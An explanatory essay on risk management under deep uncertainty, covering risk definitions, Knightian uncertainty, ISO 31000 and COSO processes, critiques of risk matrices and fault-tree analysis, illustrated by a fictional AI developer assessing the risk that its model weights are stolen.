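# Managing risk under deep uncertainty in organisations, and its application to frontier AI

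## What is risk, and when is uncertainty deep?

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong in an activity, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing the danger to a level that someone is prepared to accept. Nuclear operators, airlines, banks, hospitals and chemical plants all do it. Their methods work best where accidents happen often enough for past records to show how many to expect. An insurer that covers a million cars, for example, knows roughly how many of them will crash next year. Nobody knows the likelihood of a reactor meltdown, the collapse of a banking system or the misuse of a new technology nearly as well. Experts often disagree about how likely such disasters are, and sometimes about how they would happen.

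Specialists call this condition deep uncertainty. It has become a practical problem for the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has much experience of what such a model does in the world.

### Definitions of risk

A definition that many engineers use comes from two consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events then becomes a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets,

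R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

To plot risk as a curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and keeps a running total of their probabilities, starting with the worst. The curve shows, for any amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

A shorter definition of risk is probability multiplied by consequence, which gives the expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* describes it as often used, and presents the set of triplets as the more general version. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter definition misleading. To see why, suppose one activity has a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. Both have an expected loss of 0.1 deaths a year, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. The second activity carries tail risk, the risk of rare, very severe outcomes,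 which can't be seen from the average alone.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whatever its likelihood. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is equally a hazard to someone in a rowboat and someone on a large liner, although only the person in the rowboat runs a great risk. Researchers who study natural disasters also distinguish exposure and vulnerability from the hazard itself. In the scheme that Nathaniel Cooke summarises, an earthquake is the hazard, a village in the earthquake zone is exposed to it, and badly constructed houses make the village vulnerable. These distinctions help people identify several ways to reduce harm, most of which don't involve preventing the earthquake.

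*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares how two international standards define risk. ISO 31000, which sets out a risk management process for organisations of any type, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. For an AI company, the possibility that a rival launches a product first is therefore a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. Harm to a stranger who never used the product always counts under Guide 51, but counts under ISO 31000 only to the extent that the company has made avoiding it an objective. The paper gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI, which seems right for severe harm to the public.

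### Chance and lack of knowledge

An outcome can be hard to predict for two reasons. A player who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict which face will come up, because the roll varies by chance. This is called aleatory uncertainty. If the player suspects that the die is loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A thousand practice rolls would resolve most of the doubt about whether the die is loaded, but even if they showed it to be fair, the player still could not predict the next roll.

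Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. A *frequency* is how often something would happen over many repetitions. A *probability* is a degree of belief, and they proposed giving it a scale using a lottery basket of 1,000 well-mixed coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. You can use the same scale to express your confidence about a horse race that will take place only once.

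They then used both terms to amend their definition of risk. Each scenario now has a curve showing how the analyst's belief is spread over its possible frequencies, instead of a single probability. An analyst can then make statements such as "we are 90 percent confident that an accident with 100 or more deaths happens no more than once in 10,000 years". The 90 percent describes the analyst's knowledge of the accident frequency, which is itself a property of the plant.

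They also answered critics of a large American study of reactor accidents, who had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete, so the total could not be trusted. They proposed adding a category, "other", for everything nobody had thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such event had yet occurred. This is better than leaving the category out, but the estimate is less reassuring than it seems. If unforeseen accidents happened on average once in 1,000 years of operation, there would still be about a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of seeing none in 1,000 years. The third question also remains open, because it is hard to say how much damage an accident would do when nobody can describe it.

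### Can every uncertainty have a probability?

The American economist Frank Knight drew a different line in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He kept the word "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from records of similar cases. A champagne producer who knows what share of bottles will burst can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. "Uncertainty", for Knight, was the remainder, where the situation is too singular for any such calculation, as when an entrepreneur bets on a product that nobody has sold before. He thought that profit was the reward for bearing it. (Knight's "risk" is therefore much narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's, which covers any possible loss, with good odds or without them.)

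Many statisticians deny that Knight's remainder exists. Leonard Savage gave the classic argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if she had one probability for every event and one value for every outcome, and chose the action with the highest average value. We can find her probability that a given company fails this year by offering her a choice between $100 if it fails and $100 if she draws a coupon numbered *k* or lower from the basket. We then adjust *k* until she does not mind which bet she gets. If that happens at 40, her probability is 0.04, however little she knows about the company. This is the Bayesian position, named after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem gives the rule for changing such a probability given new evidence. Kaplan and Garrick hold a version of it, writing that when data are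 insufficient "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the policy research institute RAND, published a thought experiment that puts pressure on Savage's conditions. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody will disclose. You draw one ball, and there are four bets:

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
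|---|---|---|
| A | red | 30 |
| B | black | between 0 and 60 |
| C | red or yellow | between 30 and 90 |
| D | black or yellow | 60 |

Many people choose A over B, and many of them also choose D over C. Both choices look sensible, since each time they pick the bet whose odds they know, but no single probability of black, *b*, is consistent with both. The probability of red is 1/3, so preferring A to B means that *b* is less than 1/3. If *y* is the probability of yellow, preferring D to C means that *b* + *y* is greater than 1/3 + *y*, so *b* must also be greater than 1/3. Fear of losing money cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

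A Bayesian has several answers. One is that the choices are a mistake, like an error in arithmetic, which people correct when someone points it out. A yellow ball pays nothing under both A and B and $100 under both C and D, so it gives no reason to prefer one bet of a pair to the other. A second answer is that people suspect a trick. Someone who thinks the organiser filled the urn after hearing which bet was on offer has good reason to avoid B and C, and is not being inconsistent. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa added a third answer. A player can toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow. Her chance of winning is then exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow, the same as for red, so the unknown proportion should not worry her.

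Raiffa's argument is elegant, but it applies only to someone who can take either side of the bet. A company that launches a dangerous product has only one side, and so do the people who live next to the factory. Ellsberg also reported that some thoughtful people stood by their choices after hearing the objection, which counts against the view that they had simply made a mistake. One mathematical alternative gives black a lower number of 0, called its Belief, and an upper number of 2/3, called its Plausibility. Savage's procedure can always extract a single number, but the urn example supports the modest conclusion that people may reasonably want to know how much evidence is behind that number before they stake anything on it.

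### Levels of uncertainty

Knight's two categories are too coarse for planning. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) treats uncertainty as any departure from complete determinism, which makes it a matter of degree. The scale developed from this work has four levels between perfect knowledge and total ignorance, neither of which anyone quite reaches.

| Level | What people know | Everyday example |
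|---|---|---|
| 1 | The past is a good enough guide | When the post will arrive |
| 2 | The possible futures and their probabilities | Which supermarket queue to join |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Whether to keep an umbrella in the car |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, and little about what leads to which | Which profession to choose at eighteen |
| 4b | Only that something unforeseen may happen | What a newborn should learn for a job in the 2080s |

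Deep uncertainty is level 4. (Another version has five levels, with a separate level for futures that people can rank by likelihood but cannot assign probabilities to.) The levels apply separately to each part of a problem: outside events, the system's response to them, the results, and the weight different people give those results.

Placing a problem on the wrong level of uncertainty can be expensive. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, several studies forecast its passenger numbers. Most did not account for competition from low-cost airlines or for ferry companies changing their prices in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened, traffic was still below the forecasts. More careful statistics on cross-Channel travel would not have helped much, because the analysts' model of the market was wrong.

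The standard definition of deep uncertainty covers mistakes of that sort. According to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main forces at work are related
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
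- how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND's current definition of deep uncertainty, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, has the same three parts. Later writers define it more broadly, as not knowing, or not agreeing on, the outside context, how the system works and where its boundaries are, or which outcomes matter and their relative importance.

The words "cannot agree" answer much of the Bayesian objection, because Savage's theorem is about one person. Suppose one director puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Each may be consistent, but the board still has no agreed probability. It could average the two and get about 5 percent, but neither director believes that figure, and it is almost exactly half the first director's estimate. Directors, regulators and neighbours rarely have identical evidence, so they can disagree even if Kaplan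 and Garrick are right that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk. They may also value the outcomes differently, and no amount of evidence will settle how they should value them.

Deep uncertainty does not justify refusing to give probabilities. Climate researchers have long disagreed about this. Some say that nobody can derive a reliable distribution for future emissions. Others reply that if experts don't give odds, people who know less will. Both have a point, and a planner can account for both by considering the probabilities and then asking how the plan would fare if they were badly wrong. Lempert and colleagues built a method, Robust Decision Making, around that question.

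### Who studies risk

Risk analysis is the study of what could happen, how likely it is and how severe it would be. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) uses the term only for work that produces numbers, and calls it qualitative assessment when the result is an adjective such as "small". Risk management is everything an organisation does to remove a risk or reduce it to an acceptable level. Risk governance is the set of rules and institutions that determine who may take a risk, who checks them and who is accountable for the result.

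Research on these subjects is scattered across several fields. Economists ask how people choose under uncertainty and who bears the losses. Safety engineers trace how failing parts lead to accidents, and decision scientists design procedures for choosing when forecasts are poor. Sociologists study why organisations overlook dangers that some of their own staff can see. Management scholars and accountants look at how boards and risk departments work in practice. These groups read too little of each other's work. Cooke complains that forecasters and others who worry about global catastrophes have overlooked much of what disaster and safety researchers know.

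### Why frontier AI is a hard case

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier AI. Their models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then perform many tasks, from writing software to answering chemistry questions. Several of these companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy setting out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

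Some of the risk from these models is ordinary. How often a model gives wrong answers about drug doses is a level 2 problem, because a developer can count the errors in a large sample of conversations. But all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions are hard to answer for the severe risks.

The maker of an infusion pump can list its uses. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a general-purpose model can do depends on the context, the user's instructions, the tools connected to it and the other software around it, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Likelihood is even harder to estimate, because the record is short and each new model differs from the ones that produced it. Some of the harm would also come from people who, unlike a faulty pump, adapt to the safeguards they meet. The possible consequences include serious cyberattacks and threats to national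 security, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus in the field against which to check an estimate.

Frontier AI developers face potentially severe outcomes with both sparse data and disputed models. Other industries have faced each of these difficulties. Nuclear engineers had few accidents to learn from, but they agreed on the physics of the reactor. Insurers can draw on long records of storms, even though climate models are disputed.

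This is why their frameworks rely largely on capability thresholds, which are limits defined by what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A company can test for a capability without knowing how many people would misuse it or how often they would succeed. It still needs estimates of both to judge the risk from the test result.

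## How does an organisation manage risk, step by step?

In the middle of the twentieth century, most large companies dealt with risk by buying insurance. Some of the people who bought it noticed that a factory could save more by fitting sprinklers than by haggling over its fire premium, and that it was cheaper to pay for small, regular losses out of income than to insure against them. By the 1970s many of them were called risk managers. Exchange rates and interest rates became less stable in the same decade, and finance departments began to buy contracts that offset losses from these changes. A company might then have one team for insurance, another for currencies and a third for factory safety, but nobody to compare the risks they handled. Enterprise risk management (ERM), which spread from the 1990s, brings all of an organisation's risks into one system, with reports to its top management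 and board.

Two guides shape much of this work. *Risk management* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and better known as ISO 31000, describes a process. The other, from an American group called COSO, focuses more on strategy and the board. ISO 31000 is only guidance, and ISO says organisations cannot use it for certification, so a company that claims to follow it has no certificate to prove it. The comment period for the draft third edition of ISO 31000 ended in March 2026.

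Suppose a fictional AI developer, Larch, has just trained a new model and plans to release it in three months. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, fit in a two-terabyte file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers could run the model and strip out its safeguards. Larch is deciding what to do about the risk that someone steals the file.

### Scope and criteria

The first step is to decide what the exercise covers. Larch limits it to the weights of this one model, for as long as the company keeps them. It also has to decide whether to include the backup copy at its cloud provider. Leaving the backup out would save time, but the result would be worthless because a thief needs only one copy. Larch then describes its circumstances. Criminals and foreign intelligence agencies want the model, and 140 employees can open the file. ISO 31000 points out that an organisation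 can itself be a source of risk. Larch is one because its researchers have deadlines and want quick access.

Larch also has to set its risk criteria, which define how much of each type of risk it may take and how it will measure likelihood and consequences. Criteria can be in words, as in Ziosi and colleagues' example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Larch uses a number instead, and requires the chance of theft to be below 1 percent a year on the highest estimate that any of its assessors can defend.

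ISO 31000 puts this step before the assessment, which makes it harder for managers to choose a limit they already know they can meet. But the standard also tells organisations to keep reviewing their criteria and amend them if necessary, so Larch could still raise the limit to 3 percent later. It gives no guidance on whether 1 percent is a reasonable limit for a danger that falls mostly on other people.

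### Identification

Next, Larch looks for ways the theft could happen. ISO 31000 recommends that an organisation identify all of them, whether or not it controls the source, and that the people involved consider their own assumptions and biases.

A heading such as "cybersecurity" is too vague for anyone to act on. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, guidance from the American standards agency NIST (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), lists four parts of a complete scenario: the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event possible, the resources affected and the expected result. Larch writes: "An attacker uses an engineer's login to copy the weights, and a criminal group then runs the model without safeguards." A bribed employee could cause the same loss, but login checks would not stop her, so Larch gives that route its own entry.

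### Analysis

Analysis means working out how likely the event is, how bad it would be and how well the existing controls work. The last is easy to neglect. ISO 31000 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and adds that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. Larch's engineers, for example, log in with a physical security key, but testers hired to break in get around the keys by phoning the help desk and pretending to be engineers who have lost theirs.

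Larch's head of security puts the chance of theft at 2 percent a year, and the testers put it at 10 percent. There are too few known thefts of this kind to show who is right, so Larch records both figures and the reasons for them instead of averaging them. Probabilistic risk assessment, which builds such a figure from the chances of smaller failures, might narrow the gap. ISO 31000 allows risks to be analysed in words, numbers or both. It warns that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several techniques in such cases.

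Severity is no easier to estimate. Larch might lose $500 million in sales, and a company that considered only its own commercial objectives would count only that loss. But the harm to other people could range from nothing, if the thief never uses the model, to many deaths, if the model helps someone carry out an attack.

### Evaluation

Larch now compares the results with its criteria. ISO 31000 lists five possible decisions: do nothing more, consider treatment, analyse further, keep the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. The estimates of 2 and 10 percent are both above 1 percent, so Larch has to act, and it doesn't need to settle which estimate is right first.

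### Treatment

Treatment is ISO's word for whatever an organisation does about a risk. The standard gives seven options, which can be combined.

| Option in ISO 31000 | What it could mean at Larch |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Cancel the release and delete the weights |
| Take more risk for an opportunity | Give more researchers access, to speed up their work |
| Remove the source | Disconnect the weights from every outside network |
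| Change the likelihood | Cut the number of people with access from 140 to 12 |
| Change the consequences | Retrain the model without dangerous biology data, so that a stolen copy is less useful |
| Share the risk | Insure against lost sales |
| Retain the risk | Accept it, as an informed decision |

Corporate risk management began with insurance, but insurance would help only Larch's shareholders here. Transferring or accepting a risk does not reduce the harm, which is why Ziosi and colleagues use the term "mitigation" where ISO uses "treatment".

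Larch lets only 12 people keep their access to the weights. It also limits data leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte a second. At that rate a thief would need about 23 days to copy the file, which gives the staff time to notice. ISO 31000 warns that treatments can bring new risks. In this case, researchers who lose their access may start to keep unofficial copies.

The head of security now estimates the chance of theft at 0.3 percent a year, and the testers estimate it at 2 percent. The disagreement matters this time because only the lower estimate is below the limit. Larch's managers want to release the model, so they have an obvious reason to prefer that estimate. But under the rule they adopted at the start, they must use the higher one, so they have to reduce the risk further or ask the board to accept it.

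### Monitoring, recording and reporting

In practice, organisations go back and forth between the steps, although diagrams of the process show a sequence. Throughout the process, staff following ISO 31000 also consult the people who know about the risk or may be harmed by it, check whether the controls still work, and record what they decide and why.

Much of this ends up in a risk register, a list of identified risks with their ratings, owners and planned responses. Larch's entry might look like this:

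| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker gets an engineer's login, for example by deceiving the help desk |
| Event | The attacker copies the model's weights |
| Consequence | Other people run the model without safeguards, and may use it in serious attacks; about $500 million in lost sales |
| Likelihood | 0.3 to 2 percent a year; assessors disagree, and there is no useful record |
| Controls | Security keys; 12 people with access; limit of one megabyte a second on outgoing data |
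| Indicator | Number of accounts with access (alert above 12); data leaving in a day (alert above 20 gigabytes) |
| Owner | Head of security |
| Response | Reduce further: require two people to approve any copy, and repeat the break-in test within 60 days |
| Status | Above the 1 percent limit; board to decide before release |

The indicator should give a warning before the loss occurs. If the number of accounts rose from 12 to 30, the estimate of 0.3 to 2 percent would be out of date, even if nothing had been stolen. The owner is accountable for the risk and has the authority to manage it. If the head of research can grant access without asking the head of security, then the head of security may be listed as the owner but lacks that authority.

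Large organisations build one register for the whole enterprise from the registers of individual systems and departments. Quinn and colleagues describe how staff combine the entries, put them on a common scale and select the most important for senior executives. Executives need a short list, but a summary can easily leave out the most important information. For example, Larch's board may see "model theft: medium" without learning that the assessors disagree by a factor of almost seven.

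### What COSO adds

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of five American accounting and finance associations. It published a framework for enterprise risk management (ERM) in 2004 and rewrote it in 2017. The 2017 version, as quoted by Quinn and colleagues, defines ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices that organisations integrate with strategy-setting and use to manage risk as they create, preserve and realise value.

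Larch began its exercise when the model already existed. Under COSO's framework, its managers should have discussed the theft of weights earlier, when they were deciding whether to build a model worth stealing. Managers using the framework consider whether a strategy fits the organisation's mission, what risks the strategy brings, and what could stop the organisation from carrying it out. If Larch's stated mission is to develop AI safely, training a model it cannot protect would not fit that mission, even if every later step went to plan.

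COSO also uses the concept of risk appetite, the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuing its objectives. Senior leaders set it in broad terms, and people lower down turn it into measurable limits. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite statement is that email should be available for the large majority of the day, and the matching tolerance is that it must not fail for more than five minutes during core hours. Larch's 1 percent limit is also a tolerance. Without such a limit, a board that declares a "very low appetite" for losing a model has not ruled anything out.

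The board's duty is to oversee this system, while top management runs it. Because the board sees the whole organisation, it can also consider how risks combine. Ten risks may each be within their limits but still be too much together, especially if one stolen login could trigger several of them. Enterprises are expected to consider a growing range of risks together. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that covers "super intelligence" alongside privacy and supply chains.

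### Three classes of risk in a company

Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes argued in *Managing Risks: A New Framework* (2012) that it is a mistake to use the same process for every risk, as the steps so far have done. (This Kaplan is a Harvard accounting professor, not the nuclear consultant.) They thought companies too often treat risk management as writing rules and making sure people follow them. Their opening example is BP, whose chief executive made safety his priority in 2007 and brought in rules such as one requiring lids on coffee cups while walking. Three years later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico.

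They divided risks into three classes. *Preventable risks* come from inside the organisation and bring it no benefit, such as fraud or a skipped safety check. Rules, training, clear values and internal audit work well against these risks, and the aim is to reduce them as close to zero as the cost allows.

*Strategy risks* are risks that a company takes on purpose in the hope of gain. For example, a bank that never made a bad loan would be lending too little. No rule can determine how much of this risk is right, so Kaplan and Mikes recommend organised debate. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, independent experts challenge the engineers' designs while there is still time to change them. At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, staff in workshops voted anonymously on how likely and how serious each risk was, then discussed the results.

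*External risks*, such as earthquakes and wars, come from outside the company, and it cannot prevent them. It can try to imagine them and limit the damage by using stress tests, scenarios and war games in which one team plays a competitor.

The scheme is useful because each class of risk calls for a different kind of meeting, with different people. It is hard to apply to the theft of Larch's model, though, because this theft would need a cause from each class. An engineer who shares a password is a preventable risk, a foreign intelligence agency that wants the model is an external risk, and the decision to build the model was a strategy risk. If Larch classified the theft only as preventable, it would write stricter password rules and never discuss whether to build the model. It is safer to classify each cause separately than to put the whole risk in one class.

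### Risks that concern more than one organisation

Unlike Kaplan and Mikes, who wrote for company executives, the German sociologist Ortwin Renn wrote for governments and others who deal with risks to the public. His white paper *Risk Governance* (2005) sets out a framework for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent foundation in Switzerland. The framework has much in common with ISO 31000, but its first step is to find out how different groups see the problem. Those using it then carry out the usual scientific assessment and a concern assessment, which studies what people fear or hope for and why. They judge whether the risk is acceptable only after completing both.

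Renn sorted risks by what people know about them and whether they agree. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Type | What makes it difficult | Example | Handling | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little; cause and effect are clear | Falls from ladders | Standard rules and routine checks | Regulators and the people who do the work |
| Complex | Many causes interact, but experts can model them | Failure of a power grid | Expert analysis and safety margins | Specialists from several fields as well |
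| Uncertain | Evidence cannot settle what may happen or how likely it is | Effects of a new chemical over decades | Small, reversible steps and preparation for surprises | Those who would gain or lose as well |
| Ambiguous | People read the evidence differently or disagree about what is acceptable | Genetic screening of embryos | Open debate before a decision | The wider public as well |

These types match the parts of deep uncertainty fairly well. A risk belongs in the third row if people dispute the models and probabilities, and in the fourth if they dispute how to value the outcomes. Public consultation commonly fails when the method doesn't suit the type of risk. For example, more data from experts will not end a disagreement about values, and a public debate is a poor way to find out whether a power grid will fail.

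The theft of a model's weights is at least uncertain, and it is also ambiguous. Some AI developers publish their weights because they believe wide access does more good than harm. Larch would consider it a disaster for strangers to have a copy of its model, while these developers would consider it a success. A better estimate of the chance of theft would not settle that disagreement.

The framework's main weakness is that somebody has to decide which row a risk belongs in. A company has an incentive to call its own risk simple, and its critics have an incentive to say it is not, because handling a simple risk involves the fewest outsiders and the least delay.

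### What is wrong with risk matrices?

Many organisations use a risk matrix to choose which entries in a register deserve attention first. A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood rating and a severity rating into a priority level. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces one from the US Army. It has five rows, from "almost never" (1 point) to "almost certain" (5), and four columns, from "negligible" (1) to "catastrophic" (4). The number in each cell is 0.4 times the likelihood points plus 0.6 times the severity points, and the cells are green, yellow, orange or red. (Wall writes the formula as a product, but the numbers in the cells are sums.)

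Suppose Larch's staff rate the theft of the weights "unlikely" and "catastrophic". The score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, which is orange. They rate the loss of laptops "almost certain" and "marginal", which scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, also orange. Many organisations multiply the two ratings instead, which would give the loss of laptops a score of 10 and the theft of the weights a score of 8.

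The points show only the order of the categories, so a catastrophe scores twice as much as a marginal loss even though it may be ten thousand times worse. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing these scales with real quantities, such as dollars, deaths and probabilities.

The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), which examined the mathematics of the tables and found several faults. Matrices have poor resolution. A typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent, because many pairs get the same rating or fall in cells whose ranges of risk overlap. Matrices can also give identical ratings to very different risks, which is called range compression. If the top category is "more than 1,000 deaths", it includes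 both an accident that kills 1,100 people and one that kills ten million. Users also have to interpret the categories for themselves, and two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, which is its most surprising fault. In a four-cell matrix, for example, severity and probability might each run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5, medium if only one is above, and high if both are.

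- Hazard A has severity 0.4 and probability 0.35. Both are below 0.5, so it is low. The product, its expected loss, is 0.14.
- Hazard B has severity 0.6 and probability 0.15. Its severity is above 0.5, so it is medium. The product is only 0.09.

A manager who trusted the matrix would deal with B first, although A has the larger expected loss.

The matrix also misranks other pairs like A and B. Both hazards lie on the line where probability equals 0.75 minus severity, so worse events are less likely. A hazard on that line with severity *s* has an expected loss of *s*(0.75 − *s*), which peaks at about 0.141 when *s* = 0.375 and falls equally on both sides. The low cell contains the middle of the line, from *s* = 0.25 to *s* = 0.5, where the expected loss is never below 0.125. The medium cells contain the two ends, where it is always below 0.125. No hazard on the line is rated high, because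 both values would have to be above 0.5 and they add up to only 0.75. So whenever the matrix ranks one of these hazards above another, the ranking is wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

Cox called risk matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, a publishing and software company, he wrote that they can be very useful when probability and severity rise together. But he thought the opposite pattern, in which more severe events are less likely, may be common in practice. Small fires, for example, are more frequent than large ones.

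Could a better design solve the problem? Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, sets out Cox's answer. He proposed three rules:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small increase in both probability and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red.
- Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends.

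Only one way of colouring a three-by-three table with three colours satisfies all three rules. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

In that pattern, the whole bottom row is green. That row holds the least likely events, including the most severe of them, so the most consistent matrix gives rare catastrophes the lowest priority.

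### The defence of matrices, and what can replace them

Some people who run risk workshops defend matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, but finds them very effective for getting quick results from a group and for presenting data. This is a fair point, because when one engineer puts a risk in the top row and another in the bottom row, they will probably start to explain what they know, and that conversation may be more useful than the rating.

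In a reply to Cox, Julian Talbot also objected that the paper's table of consequences was a poor example and that it lacked proper descriptions of likelihood. One reader of Eight to Late, who worked on crewed spaceflight, reported that his programme defined all five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms. Careful definitions like these help with Cox's complaint that users interpret the categories differently, but they don't stop the matrix from ranking risks in the wrong order. It reversed A and B even though both had exact values.

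A better objection is that Cox judged matrices by expected loss, which is a poor guide to tail risk. Perhaps B should rank above A because it would do more damage if it happened. But dislike of severe outcomes cannot explain another of the matrix's rankings. It gives a medium rating to a hazard with severity 0.15 and probability 0.6, which places that hazard above A even though it is less severe and has a smaller expected loss. Wall makes the related complaint that a matrix leaves out how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, unless the decision-maker chose the colours.

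The simplest replacement is a range with units, such as Larch's "0.3 to 2 percent a year". Larch could then compare the range directly with its limit, without assigning a colour. With more data, an analyst can draw a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's. Quinn and colleagues include such a curve alongside a matrix.

Wall shows how to produce the figures for such a curve, using earthquake damage over 20 years. Geologists estimate the frequency and size of earthquakes, and engineers and insurers estimate the damage each size would do. A computer then simulates the 20 years many times and counts how often each total cost occurs. The person deciding must also say what cost counts as a loss, a judgement that a matrix would leave implicit in its colours. On Wall's scale, the same simulation shows a significant risk if that threshold is 20, but no significant risk if it is above about 27.8.

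Wall's method depends on knowledge that Larch does not have. Geologists have long records of earthquakes, and strengthening a building does not affect when or where earthquakes happen, whereas thieves may adapt to new defences. A simulation of model theft would turn a few disputed guesses into a smooth curve that looked much more reliable than it was. It would be better to keep a risk like this out of the general ranking and give the board the full register entry, including both estimates and the assessors' reasons for disagreeing.

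## How are probabilities put on rare accidents?

Larch's assessors each guessed the yearly chance of a theft directly. But engineers who lack a record of accidents usually break the accident into smaller events that they can count. A power company may have no record of a reactor core melting, but it has plenty of records of pumps failing to start. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the probabilities of these smaller failures.

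### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water, and one valve that all the water passes through. The system fails if the valve sticks or if both pumps fail. In the tree, an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes when all of them are necessary. For two events, A and B, the formulas are:

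- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Two events are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other. P(B given A) then equals P(B), so the AND gate multiplies P(A) by P(B).

Say that each pump fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when it has to start, and that the valve sticks on 1 in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the tree looks like this:

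```
Cooling fails (OR)            0.0011
├── Valve sticks              0.001
└── Both pumps fail (AND)     0.0001
    ├── Pump A fails          0.01
    └── Pump B fails          0.01
```

The valve accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, so adding a second valve beside it would help far more than adding a third pump.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards to the possible results. Suppose a pipe leaks once in ten years on average, and operators who lose the emergency cooling improvise another water supply nine times out of ten.

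| Emergency cooling | Improvised supply | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe shutdown | 0.1 × 0.9989 = 0.09989 |
| Fails | Works | Narrow escape | 0.1 × 0.0011 × 0.9 = 0.000099 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.1 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.000011 |

The frequency in the last row is about once in 90,000 years. Much of the data behind it came from a few years of pump tests, so estimating it didn't require 90,000 years of observation. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences.

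### What the independence assumption does

Larch has three barriers against the theft of its model: security keys, a check that the account is one of the 12 with access, and the limit on outgoing data. Suppose each barrier fails on 1 in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one administrator's account can reset the keys, add names to the access list and lift the data limit. An attacker who takes over that account defeats all three barriers. This is a common-cause failure, one event that defeats several safeguards at once. Let *p* be the chance that a barrier fails, and β the share of those failures that come from the common cause. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1,

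P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007.

The result is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than before, even though each barrier on its own is just as reliable. Nearly all of this probability comes from the first term. Adding a fourth barrier under the same administrator would barely change it, but giving each barrier a different administrator could reduce it sharply.

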